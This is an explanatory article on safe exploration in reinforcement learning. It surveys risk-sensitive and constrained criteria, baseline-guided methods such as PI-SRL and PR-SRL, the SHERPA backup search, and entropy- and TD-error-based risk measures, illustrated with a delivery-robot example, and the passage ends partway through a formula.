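# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: prior knowledge, risk metrics, and the UCBR and VB-RSE methods

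## What safe exploration is and where caution enters the learning process

Safe exploration is the practice of limiting what a learning agent tries, so that it avoids harm while it is still learning. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves by acting and collecting numerical rewards. The agent is not given the correct answers, so it learns that an action is bad by taking it or a similar one. In a board game or a simulator, a bad action wastes little more than computing time. When the agent is flying a real helicopter or setting a patient's drug dose, a single bad action can do damage that later learning cannot repair.

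A designer can make a reinforcement learning agent cautious by changing the goal it pursues, or by keeping the goal and restricting what the agent tries while learning.

### How the agent learns

Researchers usually model the problem as a Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the agent observes a state $s_t$ (a square on a grid, the tilt and speed of a helicopter) and picks an action $a_t$. It then receives a reward $r_{t+1}$, a single number, and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. The probabilities of the reward and new state depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

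The agent's task is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run, with distant rewards counting for less than near ones. The discounted return is the sum $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps further off counts for about a third as much. Chance plays a part, so the same policy gives different returns on different runs, and the standard optimisation criterion is the average over them, the expected discounted return:

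$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_{t+1}\Big]$$

Two policies with the same expected return are equally good by this criterion, even if one of them usually performs well but occasionally fails disastrously.

Many algorithms work through action values. The value of action $a$ in state $s$ is the expected return from taking $a$ there and following some policy afterwards. An agent that knew these values for the best possible policy could simply pick the largest one in every state. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates them from experience. After each step the agent adjusts its estimate $Q(s,a)$:

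$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a new one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$. The step size $\alpha$ sets how much of that gap each update closes.

The $\max$ in the Q-learning update refers to the action that looks best in the new state, whether or not the agent then takes it. The agent therefore always learns about the policy that picks the highest-valued action, even if it behaves differently. Researchers call this off-policy learning. Safe exploration relies heavily on it because a designer can change the exploration rule, which picks the actions tried during learning, without changing the policy the agent is learning about. However, Q-learning converges to the true optimal values only if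 the agent keeps updating every state-action pair, and a safety rule that permanently forbids some pair breaks that condition.

### Why random trials take no account of danger

An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value would often get stuck on one that happened to look good early, so it has to try others. The simplest exploration rule is ε-greedy, which takes the highest-valued action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a random action with probability $\varepsilon$.

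A common textbook exercise shows the effect of random exploration near a hazard. An agent crosses a grid from a start square to a goal square, with a cliff along the bottom edge between them. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping over the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and four possible moves, Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, which runs right along the cliff. On each square beside the cliff, the agent has a 0.025 probability of making a random move over it, so it falls in more than one in five crossings of ten such squares. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, updates toward the value of the action the agent actually takes next, including random ones, and so learns a longer path away from the edge. Sarsa collects more reward during learning, even though Q-learning's path would be better without random moves.

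Sarsa learns its detour only after it has fallen. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this problem with helicopter hovering, where ε-greedy exploration can cause constant crashes. A random explorer has to visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad, and some bad states, such as a crash, are traps that prevent further learning. García and Fernández conclude that in high-risk environments no agent can avoid every undesirable situation without some knowledge from outside its own trials. This argument seems hard to refute. Better statistical methods can help an agent generalise sooner from its mishaps, but they can't help before the first one, when it has no examples to generalise from.

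### Changing the goal or changing the trials

García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning methods into two families. One changes the optimisation criterion to account for risk. The other keeps expected return as the goal and changes how the agent explores, using either external knowledge or a risk metric, which is a number that rates how dangerous or unpredictable a state or action is.

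The criterion can change in several ways. A worst-case criterion ranks policies by their worst possible return. In an example the survey takes from Heger, one policy has a higher average return than another (311 against 310, leaving aside a term common to both), but its worst return is 44 while the other's is still 310, so the worst-case criterion ranks the second policy higher. Worst-case learning tends to be too cautious. When Gaskett tried Heger's version of Q-learning on a cliff world with random disturbances, it was so pessimistic that it did more harm than good. A risk-sensitive criterion is milder and subtracts a weighted penalty, $\mathbb{E}_\pi(R) - \beta\,\omega$, where $R$ is the return, $\beta$ sets the aversion to risk and $\omega$ is the measure of risk, often the variance of the return or the probability of ending in an error state. Constrained criteria limit some quantity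 instead of penalizing it, and a last, mixed group uses measures from finance, such as value-at-risk.

One way to make exploration safer is to give the agent external knowledge before learning starts. The winners of the helicopter task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition evolved a population of neural networks and seeded it with copies of error-free teacher policies. External knowledge can also come from demonstrations, which an algorithm uses to build a model of the system and work out a policy offline, or from a teacher who steps in during learning. It is hard to decide when the teacher should step in. Clouse had the agent ask for help whenever its action values in a state were nearly equal, but in a maze the true values are nearly equal almost everywhere, so this is a poor sign of uncertainty. Risk metrics, such as the entropy of an action's outcomes or the size of its prediction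 errors, need no teacher, but the agent usually has to learn them too.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route past an open stairwell or a long route around it. The short route earns 10 points on 95 per cent of trips and loses 10 on the other 5 per cent, when the robot falls, so its mean reward is 9 and its variance is 19. The long route earns 8 every time. Under the ordinary criterion, which compares mean rewards, the robot takes the short route. With a variance penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the short route's score drops to $9 - 1.9 = 7.1$, and the robot takes the long route.

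That is the right answer for a cautious owner, but the robot has to learn the variance first. On average it makes twenty short trips before the first fall, and until then each one earns exactly 10. The measured variance and the penalty are therefore both zero, so the "risk-averse" robot still heads for the stairs. García and Fernández observe the same problem across the literature, where most methods that change the criterion aim for a safe policy at the end of learning and repeatedly run into risky situations until their estimates settle.

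Another approach keeps the robot's goal unchanged and filters its actions. An engineer marks the stairwell on a map, and whenever a chosen action would bring the robot too close, the filter substitutes a safe one. Q-learning then updates the value of the action the robot actually carried out, using the ordinary reward. If the map is right, the robot never falls, even on the first day, but it also never learns that the short route is worth 9. It ends up on the long route, as the variance-penalised robot does. The variance-penalised robot would stay there even with perfect information, because its criterion ranks that route higher. The filtered robot takes the long route only because it lacks experience, and if the engineer removed the filter, the ordinary criterion would in time lead it to the stairs.

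The two families are less distinct than in this example. As the survey acknowledges, changing the criterion also changes which actions the agent tries, so strictly speaking the exploration family contains the criterion family. In practice, they differ in whether the agent still maximises expected return.

### Confidence bounds and two kinds of uncertainty

An agent that tracks its own uncertainty is a middle option between a penalty, which has no effect before the first accident, and a filter, which depends on a correct map. The usual tool is a confidence bound, a limit that the true value of an estimated quantity stays within with a stated probability. Confidence bounds are best known in learning for a use unrelated to safety.

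A multi-armed bandit is a reinforcement learning problem with a single state: a row of slot machines, say, with unknown average payouts. The upper confidence bound rule, UCB for short, picks at each round $t$ the action

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q_t(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_t(a)}} \,\right]$$

where $Q_t(a)$ is the average reward from action $a$ so far, $N_t(a)$ the number of times the agent has tried it, and $c$ a constant that sets how wide the bound is. The rule tries every action once to begin with. The square root is a bonus for ignorance. It shrinks each time the agent tries $a$ and creeps up while the agent tries other things. Take $c = \sqrt{2}$, a standard choice. After a hundred rounds, an action with average 1.0 over ninety tries scores about 1.32, and one with average 0.8 over ten tries scores about 1.76. The agent picks the second, because its payout could still plausibly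 be the higher one. With bounded rewards the loss from trying inferior actions grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Optimism about uncertain rewards is a poor safety rule because it sends the agent toward whatever it knows least about. García and Fernández warn that such optimism can produce unsafe exploration, since unknown states are often the dangerous ones. The same calculation makes the agent cautious when it bounds harm instead of reward, because the agent can refuse an action until the upper bound on its danger falls below some limit. Upper Confidence Bound for Risk (UCBR) is named for a bound on risk, and variance-based risk-sensitive exploration (VB-RSE) for variance.

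Variance reflects aleatoric uncertainty, and the width of a confidence bound reflects epistemic uncertainty. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) gives the usual definitions of these terms for a reinforcement learning agent. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness inherent in the environment, which more data does not reduce, and epistemic uncertainty comes from not having observed enough. On the robot's short route, the 5 per cent chance of a fall on each trip is aleatoric and stays at 5 per cent after a million trips. Uncertainty about whether the chance is 5 per cent or 1 per cent is epistemic, and enough trips will resolve it. An agent can therefore face high variance with a narrow confidence bound, as in a gamble with known odds, or a wide bound with no variance, as in a harmless corridor it has never tried.

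The standard definition of epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that "can be explained away given enough data", which Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, traces to Kendall and Gal. Young gives a counterexample with two regions and a hidden fair coin. In region 0, where all the training data lies, the observations are random and unrelated to the coin. In region 1, the observation is the result of the coin flip. Someone predicting region 1 is missing exactly one bit of information. A single observation from region 1 provides that bit, but no amount of data from region 0 provides any of it. Young also considers the case where a fraction $\eta$ of the samples comes from region 1, with some noise in those observations. The uncertainty then shrinks, but $n$ samples barely reduce it unless $\eta$ is at least around $1/n$.

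Young's paper is about prediction in general, but its result applies directly to safe exploration. A filter keeps the agent in region 0. The robot can drive the long route ten thousand times without learning anything about the stairwell, so a rule that keeps it away from the stairs until its uncertainty about them falls may keep it away forever. Information about what lies beyond the boundary has to come from a few cautious trials close to it, a model that assumes nearby states are similar, or a person who already knows.

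### Constraints, where the split blurs

A great deal of work under the name of safe exploration limits a total cost. The formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost $c(s,a)$ beside the reward, for instance 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. With $J(\pi)$ for the expected discounted return of a policy and $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected discounted cost, the problem becomes

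$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

for some limit $d$. The quantity to maximise is still the expected return, which would place the method on the exploration side. García and Fernández consider that reading and reject it, on the ground that adding a constraint is enough to transform the criterion.

The robot example shows why they are right. If the robot is allowed at most 0.02 falls per trip, always taking the short route exceeds the limit, at 0.05, and always taking the long route leaves the allowance unused. The best permitted policy takes the short route on 40 per cent of trips, which gives exactly 0.02 falls and an average of 8.4 points. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, so it never requires this kind of randomising. The constraint changes both the problem and its solution, even when the environment is perfectly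 known.

The usual way to solve such problems is again to use a penalty. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replaces the reward with $r - \lambda c$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost. The method raises $\lambda$ while the agent exceeds its limit and lowers it when there is slack. For the robot, the critical penalty is 20 points a fall, at which both routes are worth 8. During training, $\lambda$ is usually wrong. If it starts too low, the agent breaks the constraint, and if it starts too high, the agent learns slowly. The basic method therefore gives no guarantee until it has converged. Constrained Policy Optimization (Achiam and colleagues, 2017) keeps each update close to the previous policy and within the predicted cost limit, which bounds how far the policy can exceed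 the limit during training. The limit still applies to an average, so a policy that satisfies it can let the robot fall down the stairs in a particular run.

Other constraints do apply during the trials. Moldovan and Abbeel restrict the agent to policies from which it can always return to its starting point with a probability the user sets, and let it explore eagerly within that set. The 2015 classification puts this under constrained criteria, but it is also safe exploration in the ordinary sense. García and Fernández note that turning a risk metric into a constraint would move the method into the criterion family and produce a different algorithm with different results, because a metric that merely biases the choice of action guarantees nothing.

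The 2015 split is still in use ten years later. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) separates constrained decision processes from shields, which modify the agent's actions. The constrained formulation is now the prevalent one, according to Kushwaha and colleagues, who group single-agent methods into constrained optimisation, safety shields and risk-sensitive learning. They also distinguish methods that guarantee safety throughout learning from those that guarantee it only at convergence, a distinction the 2015 scheme leaves in the background. When an agent can cause damage, this distinction probably matters more than which term of the equation the designer changed.

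Shields come closest to guaranteeing safety from the first step of learning. Dalal and colleagues built one that solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the smallest change to the agent's action that keeps the next state within bounds, and it prevented all violations during training on their tasks. But a shield needs a model of the dynamics, a set of states known to be safe or a human overseer to determine what is safe, and a badly designed one can leave the agent too cautious because it has never seen parts of its environment. Guarantees during learning generally require assumptions of this sort. One of the most common is that the agent starts with a policy that is already safe, even if it performs poorly.

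## Exploring around a known safe policy

García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm on that assumption called Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning (PI-SRL). The agent copies the safe controller and then tries small variations on the copy. Whenever it reaches an unfamiliar state, it stops experimenting and returns control to the original controller. In the classification from their 2015 survey, this is exploration guided by external knowledge.

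García and Fernández designed PI-SRL for tasks with continuous states and actions. Because an action is a number or a short list of numbers, such as a steering angle, the agent can try an action slightly different from one it knows. This isn't possible when the only choices are left and right.

### Copying the baseline

The prior knowledge comes from a controller called the safe baseline policy, written $\pi_T$. In the experiments, this is always a program rather than a person. García and Fernández assume that it can demonstrate the task without accidents, that it can suggest a sensible action when the agent enters an unfamiliar state, and that it performs well below the optimum, which leaves the agent room to improve.

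The agent's copy is a list of remembered cases. Each case holds a state $s_i$, the action $a_i$ to take there, and an estimate $V(s_i)$ of the return from that state onward. In a new state $s$, the agent finds the nearest remembered state by ordinary Euclidean distance,

$$d(s, s_i) = \sqrt{\sum_j (s_j - s_{i,j})^2}$$

and takes the action stored with it, provided the match is close enough. A threshold $\theta$ decides what is close enough, and it gives the risk function:

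$$\varrho(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min_i d(s, s_i) < \theta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A known state has risk 0 and an unknown state has risk 1. The formula does not include crashes, so the agent can compute this risk before it has seen any failures. The formula also leaves out the variance of the return, which García and Fernández think is the wrong quantity to use when the danger lies in particular states.

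To set $\theta$, they run the baseline and take the average distance between one state and the next:

$$\theta = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=1}^{n-1} d(s_t, s_{t+1})$$

A state therefore counts as known if it lies within about one ordinary step of something the agent remembers.

When García and Fernández filled the memory by recording everything the baseline did on a simulated helicopter, the copy still crashed continually after 100 episodes and 600,000 stored cases. The copy uses the nearest stored action, which is never quite the one the baseline would have chosen. Over thousands of steps, these small errors carry the copy into states that the recording does not cover.

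PI-SRL instead lets the unfinished copy act from the start. In a known state, the agent takes the stored action. In an unknown state, the baseline acts, and the agent stores that state and action as a new case. New cases therefore cover the states that the copy's mistakes lead to, where they are needed. If the memory outgrows a fixed limit, the agent deletes the cases it uses least. With a limit of 49,735 cases, the helicopter copy flew without crashing. In two simpler tasks, parking a car and balancing a pole, the copy handled nearly every step by itself after 40 to 50 trials, and the agent had no accidents during those trials.

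### Adding noise and handing back control

A copy can't be expected to outperform the original, so the agent now has to improve on it. It first runs the copy for a while and sets each $V(s_i)$ to the average return that followed the first visit to that state in an episode. Then it starts to experiment. In a known state, it draws its action from a normal distribution centred on the stored action:

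$$a' \sim \mathcal{N}(a_i, \sigma^2)$$

In an unknown state, the agent takes the baseline's action without noise until it returns to a known state.

The agent changes its memory only at the end of an episode, and only if the episode's total reward came within 5 per cent of the best so far. If the best helicopter episode scored −13,940, for example, an episode that scored below about −14,637 changes nothing. After a good enough episode, the agent computes the temporal-difference error $\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$ for each known state. If $\delta$ is positive, the noisy action replaces the stored one and $V(s)$ rises by $\alpha\delta$. If $\delta$ is negative, the stored case stays the same. The agent also adds the episode's unknown states to its memory, together with the baseline's actions, so the known region gradually expands.

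These rules protect the copy from bad experience, but they also mean that the agent learns almost nothing from a crash. A crashed episode normally scores too low to count, so the agent keeps no record of it or of where it happened. García and Fernández also describe the rule of accepting only positive errors as risk-seeking. In a noisy environment, an action can enter memory because of one lucky outcome, though the small exploration noise limits how far any single replacement can move the policy.

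The standard deviation $\sigma$ of the noise is the method's risk parameter. At $\sigma = 0$, the agent repeats its stored actions and discovers no better ones. With a little noise it stays in or near the known region, and with a lot it often ends up far outside it. Since $\sigma$ is in the units of the action, its useful range varies widely between tasks. García and Fernández recommend starting at $9 \times 10^{-7}$ and raising $\sigma$ until the policy is good enough or the damage is too high. The weakness of this procedure is that a user can find the upper limit of $\sigma$ only by having accidents.

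In the parking task, the baseline drives the car to its garage by the long way round an obstacle. After 50 trials at high noise, the agent had found a path on the same side but closer to the obstacle. By trial 100 it had found a shorter path on the other side, and by trial 200 it had dropped the old route from memory because it no longer used it.

### Results in four domains

García and Fernández tested PI-SRL in four simulated domains and compared it with two other methods. One was the evolutionary algorithm that won the 2009 helicopter competition, which also starts from safe teacher policies. The other was a risk-sensitive method by Geibel and Wysotzki, which maximises $\xi V(s) - \rho(s)$, where $\rho(s)$ is the probability of ending in failure and $\xi$ weights reward against risk. To make the comparison fairer, they started the risk-sensitive learner from the same copied policy as PI-SRL.

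| Domain | State and action variables | Failure | Episodes per run | Baseline's average score per episode | $\sigma$ with the highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car parking | 3 and 1 | Hitting a wall or the obstacle | 500 | 4.75 | $9 \times 10^{-2}$ |
| Pole-balancing | 4 and 1 | Pole tilts over 12 degrees, or cart leaves the track | 12,000 | 9,292 | $9 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Helicopter hovering | 12 and 4 | Crash | 5,000 | −78,036 | $9 \times 10^{-3}$ |
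| Business simulator | 12 and 10 | Bankruptcy | 100 | €5.24 million profit | $9 \times 10^{1}$ |

In car parking, a noise level of $\sigma = 9 \times 10^{-4}$ caused no collisions, but the agent hardly improved on its baseline. At $9 \times 10^{-2}$, it collected 3,053 points over 500 trials, or about 6.1 per trial, and hit something 78.8 times on average, or about once every six trials. With ten times more noise, it collided more often and earned less reward. The evolutionary method reached a similar final level with more collisions, and the risk-sensitive method kept hitting the wall when its weights favoured reward.

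Pole-balancing went better because the best policy is also the safest one. The reward is highest with the pole upright and the cart in the middle of the track, so as the agent improved, its known region shrank toward the centre and away from failure. In the high-noise runs, García and Fernández counted 126 failures in the first 4,000 trials and 117 in the remaining 8,000. The risk-sensitive learner, set to minimise risk alone, kept failing for about 6,000 episodes before it learned its risk function, and the policy it then followed was safe but weak.

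The helicopter task, which has varying wind, is the hardest of the control tasks. The evolutionary method earned the most reward on it, with a total of −71.3 million over 5,000 episodes, compared with −75.7 million for PI-SRL at $\sigma = 9 \times 10^{-3}$. It also crashed considerably more often, but all its crashes came early in learning, while PI-SRL's came later.

The helicopter result with less noise is probably the more important one for anyone with a real helicopter. At $\sigma = 9 \times 10^{-4}$, PI-SRL did not crash in any of ten runs, and its total reward was −180.1 million, or about −36,000 an episode. García and Fernández call this performance quite weak, but the copied policy it started from scored −85,130 an episode, so the agent more than halved its average loss without crashing.

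In the business simulator, the agent runs a company against five hand-coded competitors, making decisions such as pricing and advertising, and goes bankrupt if it loses more than 10 per cent of its net assets. It never went bankrupt at $\sigma = 9$ or below, but did a few times at $\sigma = 90$, where it earned the most. The risk-sensitive method failed here because 100 episodes produced too few bankruptcies for it to learn its risk function.

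García and Fernández conclude that PI-SRL obtained the best reward and the fewest failures in every domain except the helicopter task. This is true of the method as a whole but not of any single noise level, since in all four domains the level that earned the most reward also caused failures.

### When the baseline is not safe

García and Fernández tested the method without a safe baseline by starting the helicopter learner from worse policies. When the starting policy crashed occasionally, the learner still reached a near-optimal policy, but it crashed more than before, mostly early on. When the starting policy crashed in nearly every episode, the learner improved somewhat but crashed often and got stuck on a mediocre policy. The agent can therefore learn from an unsafe baseline that is not terrible, but the learning is no longer safe.

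A baseline may also be safe only under the conditions in which the agent copied it. In the parking task, García and Fernández had the agent copy the baseline under random steering disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1. They then raised the standard deviation to 0.3 and set $\sigma$ to zero, so the agent took no exploratory risk. It still hit the wall repeatedly, and with even stronger disturbances it collided in every episode.

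The assumption about recovery seems harder to satisfy than the one about safe demonstrations, because the baseline takes over in exactly the states that its demonstrations never reached. A controller that hovers perfectly from a steady start may be unable to rescue a helicopter that is already tilting and sinking, and perfect hovering demonstrations would not reveal this.

Even under ordinary conditions, a policy with no recorded failures may still be unsafe. A policy that fails 3 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 100 independent trials without a failure. *SPoRt* (2025) uses this kind of reasoning to evaluate how well an agent stays safe, without assuming any knowledge of the environment. Its method relies on finite-sample bounds, which give the number of samples needed to estimate a quantity to a chosen accuracy and confidence.

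### When distance does not track danger

The risk function measures how unfamiliar a state is, so it works as a safety signal only if the unfamiliar states and the dangerous states are roughly the same. To link the two, García and Fernández assume that nearby states have similar optimal actions and that similar actions in similar states have similar effects. Both assumptions are reasonable for a hovering helicopter, but they can fail where a small change in state or action sharply changes the outcome, as at the edge of a cliff.

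Suppose the delivery robot usually moves half a metre per step, so $\theta$ is half a metre, and one of its remembered positions is 30 centimetres from the top stair. A point 10 centimetres past the edge is then 40 centimetres from a remembered state, so the risk function returns 0 there and the robot adds noise to its action as if it were in the middle of the corridor. Yet an empty, flat room that it has never entered has a risk of 1. García and Fernández acknowledge that if the edge of the known region is also the edge of the failure region, the algorithm's exploration will often lead to failure.

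Euclidean distance also adds quantities in different units. Unless someone rescales the variables, a metre of drift counts as much as a radian of tilt, though only the tilt would crash the helicopter. García and Fernández used only domains where earlier work had found Euclidean distance adequate, and left others to learn a better measure from data.

There is a problem with timing as well, and they came back to it in García and Fernández (2019), *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. With a risk function that jumps from 0 to 1, the baseline gets control only once the agent is already in unknown territory. If the helicopter is about to hit the ground by then, the baseline can only postpone the crash. The new algorithm, PR-SRL, replaces the jump with an S-shaped curve. With $d$ for the distance to the nearest remembered state, the risk is

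$$\varrho(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\frac{k}{\theta}\left(d - \theta + \frac{\theta}{k}\right)}}$$

and at each step the agent follows the baseline with probability $\varrho(s)$ and its own noisy policy otherwise. (The equation as printed in the paper has the opposite sign on $\theta/k$, but the text and the measurements fit the version here.) The constant $k$ sets the steepness. At $k = 6$, the agent hands over control 12 per cent of the time when it is half the threshold distance from anything it remembers, and 73 per cent of the time at the threshold itself.

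The term $\theta/k$ shifts the curve toward caution. In the helicopter task at $k = 12$ without the shift, the agent passed through about 717 unknown states per episode and treated 122 of them as known. The shift cut the number treated as known to 47. With the shift and $k$ at 1, 3 or 6, the agent did not crash in 5,000 episodes, averaged over ten runs, but it crashed at $k = 12$. At $k = 6$ it also earned about as much reward as PI-SRL had with the same $\sigma$. The business simulator showed the same pattern.

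This is a clear improvement on the 2012 results, where the best reward always came with failures, but it depends on the same assumptions. When García and Fernández gave PR-SRL a baseline that crashed, PR-SRL crashed too, though far less often than PI-SRL. They also say that their guidelines for choosing $\sigma$ and $k$ cannot guarantee failure-free exploration in every case.

### Searching for a way back

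Many tasks have no known safe baseline. SHERPA (Safety Handling Exploration with Risk Perception Algorithm), developed by a group at Delft University of Technology working on drones and aircraft, does not need one. *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues, 2018) describes it as finding temporary safety functions, or backups, which are sequences of actions that would bring the agent back close to a state it has already visited. Before acting, the agent searches for a backup, and if it can't find one, it does not take the action.

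SHERPA looks for a way out of a state before the agent enters it, whereas PI-SRL reacts after the agent has arrived. SHERPA does this because of the same timing problem that led to PR-SRL. Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues (2016), in *A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments*, define lead-to-fatal states as states from which every possible future ends in disaster. A drone flying at a wall too fast to stop in time is in such a state while it is still in clear air. Its sensors can detect the wall but not that the drone can no longer avoid it.

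Instead of a baseline, SHERPA requires that the agent can sense fatal states within some range and has bounds on its own dynamics, for example that a given command accelerates it by between 0.24 and 0.6 metres per second squared. Each prediction is then a range of possible states that grows with every step, so the agent can plan only a short way ahead. If the true dynamics lie outside the bounds, a backup may fail. If the bounds are very wide, the agent may find backups only for the most cautious actions.

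In simulation, SHERPA kept a simplified quadrotor out of dangerous states. *Reinforcement Learning based Algorithm with Safety Handling and Risk Perception* (Shyamsundar, Mannucci and van Kampen, 2016) combined it with Q-learning, so that an agent could learn to navigate an unknown environment while SHERPA restricted its trials. SHERPA was not sufficient for more complex dynamics, so Mannucci and colleagues developed a variant, OptiSHERPA, and tested it on altitude control for a simulated aircraft. OptiSHERPA uses safety metrics, which score each available action by the states it might lead to. One such metric in the 2016 paper uses the danger warnings the agent has received so far, and another uses how well the agent has explored the surrounding states.

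## Risk measured by entropy and by prediction error

OptiSHERPA scores an action by predicting the states it might lead to, which requires bounds on the agent's dynamics. Two earlier methods, both developed with Doina Precup at McGill University, can compute a risk score from the agent's own experience, without a baseline policy or such bounds. The score affects only the agent's choice of action. The rewards and the rule for updating $Q$ stay the same.

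### Entropy and expected reward

Law (2005), in *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis, starts from two intuitions. An action is risky if it may lead to something bad, and it is also risky if its effects are hard to predict. She combines them in one formula:

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = \lambda H(s,a) - (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[r \mid s,a]}{\max_b \big|\mathbb{E}[r \mid s,b]\big|}, \qquad H(s,a) = -\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\ln P(s' \mid s,a)$$

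$H$ is the entropy of the next state. It is zero when the agent knows where the action will take it, and it grows as the probability spreads over more states. The fraction is the action's expected immediate reward divided by the largest absolute expected immediate reward among the actions available in that state, so it lies between −1 and 1. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. García and Fernández describe the second term as the expected return, but it covers only the next step. Law adapted the measure from Yang and Qiu's *A measure of risk and a decision making model* (2005), which proposed it for choosing between gambles.

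The agent then mixes the risk with the ordinary action value and turns the result into probabilities:

$$U(s,a) = p\,\big(1 - \text{Risk}(s,a)\big) + (1-p)\,Q(s,a), \qquad \pi(s,a) = \frac{e^{U(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{U(s,b)/\tau}}$$

The second formula is the Boltzmann rule, a common alternative to ε-greedy that gives better actions higher probabilities. At a low temperature $\tau$ the agent nearly always takes the best action, and at a high temperature it chooses almost at random. With $p = 0$ this is ordinary Boltzmann exploration, and with $p = 1$ the agent considers only immediate risk.

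In the delivery robot example, dividing the rewards by ten to match the scale Law used makes the short route past the stairwell worth 0.9 and the long route 0.8. The short route has an entropy of 0.199 because of its 5 per cent chance of a fall, and the long route has an entropy of zero. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the risk is −0.401 for the short route and −0.444 for the long one. Both are negative because a good expected reward lowers the score. At $\tau = 0.05$, an ordinary Boltzmann agent takes the short route 88 per cent of the time, while an agent that also weighs risk, with $p = 0.6$, takes it 57 per cent of the time.

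Only part of that drop comes from the risk. If both routes were equally risky, the risk terms would cancel, but the rule would still multiply the gap between the two values by $1 - p = 0.4$. This is equivalent to raising the temperature from 0.05 to 0.125, which alone lowers the 88 per cent to 69. A higher $p$ therefore makes the agent more cautious where the risks differ and more random where they don't. Law noticed a symptom of this randomness, which is that her agent picks clearly bad actions more often than it should, and left a better-shaped function to future work.

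### Tests on slippery ground and near cliffs

The formula requires a model, which gives the probability of each next state and the expected reward for every action in every state. Law either gave the agent the true model or had it estimate one by counting outcomes. For example, an agent that slipped sideways on four of twenty tries of an action estimates the chance of slipping at 0.2.

To see what each term contributes, she built a grid where moves were certain except on some slippery cells. With entropy alone ($\lambda = 1$), the agent learned a path that stayed far from the slippery region. With expected reward alone, its path passed much closer. An ordinary Boltzmann agent went straight through the slippery region.

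The main experiments used two grids of 20 by 20 cells, one with a cliff close to the agent's route and one with the cliffs far away. The agent went where it intended with probability 0.8 and otherwise slipped to a neighbouring cell. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling off a cliff, and 0 for every other step. Law averaged the results over 20 runs of 100 episodes each, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.05$ throughout. She also extended the risk measure to look two steps ahead, so that the agent would react before it reached the edge.

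With the true model and Sarsa, intermediate values of $p$ did better than either extreme, starting from the first episodes. At the most cautious setting, $p = 1$, the agent had no reason to go to the goal, so it wandered for about 40,000 steps per episode. Although each step was careful, there were so many that about 70 per cent of its training episodes ended with a fall.

When the agent had to learn the model, it took twice as many episodes to reach the same training score. When the cliff was close, Sarsa could end up with a worse policy with the risk term than with plain Boltzmann exploration, although Q-learning with the risk term stayed ahead. When the cliffs were far away, the risk term helped in both conditions. Law also compared her method, at $p = 0.6$, with two exploration rules that send the agent to the states it has visited least often or least recently. Her method scored higher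 except when the agent had to learn the model and the cliff was close.

The good early results therefore depend on the agent knowing the true transition probabilities before it starts. The 2015 survey would call this external knowledge, like the engineer's map of the stairwell.

The cliff grids are also a weak test of entropy. The chance of slipping is the same nearly everywhere, so entropy barely differs between cells. Away from the cliff and the goal, every expected reward is zero, and the fraction in the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *Normalized Fractional Order Entropy-Based Decision-Making Models under Risk* (Paul and Kundu, 2026) drops the reward term in that case from its own version of the measure. Over most of the grid, the risk score is flat, and a higher $p$ only makes the agent more random. Since Law kept the temperature fixed, this added randomness may account for some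 of the difference between settings.

Law also notes that if a cliff lies between a risk-averse agent and its goal, the agent stays on the safe side until it runs out of resources. She compares the agent to yellow-eyed juncos, small birds that chose between a feeder that always held three seeds and one that held either none or six. At 19°C, when three seeds were enough to live on, they preferred the constant feeder. At 1°C, when three seeds no longer covered their energy needs, they preferred the variable one. Law suggests that $p$ could change with circumstances in the same way, but she tested only fixed values.

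### The size of prediction errors

Counting transitions works on a grid of 400 cells. It is hopeless for a helicopter whose state is a list of twelve continuous numbers. Gehring and Precup (2013), in *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors*, avoid the model altogether by reusing the temporal-difference error $\delta$, which the agent already computes at every step to update $Q$. They define the controllability of an action as

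$$C(s,a) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\delta_t| \;\big|\; s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\big]$$

and estimate it with a running average:

$$C(s,a) \leftarrow C(s,a) - \alpha'\big(|\delta_t| + C(s,a)\big)$$

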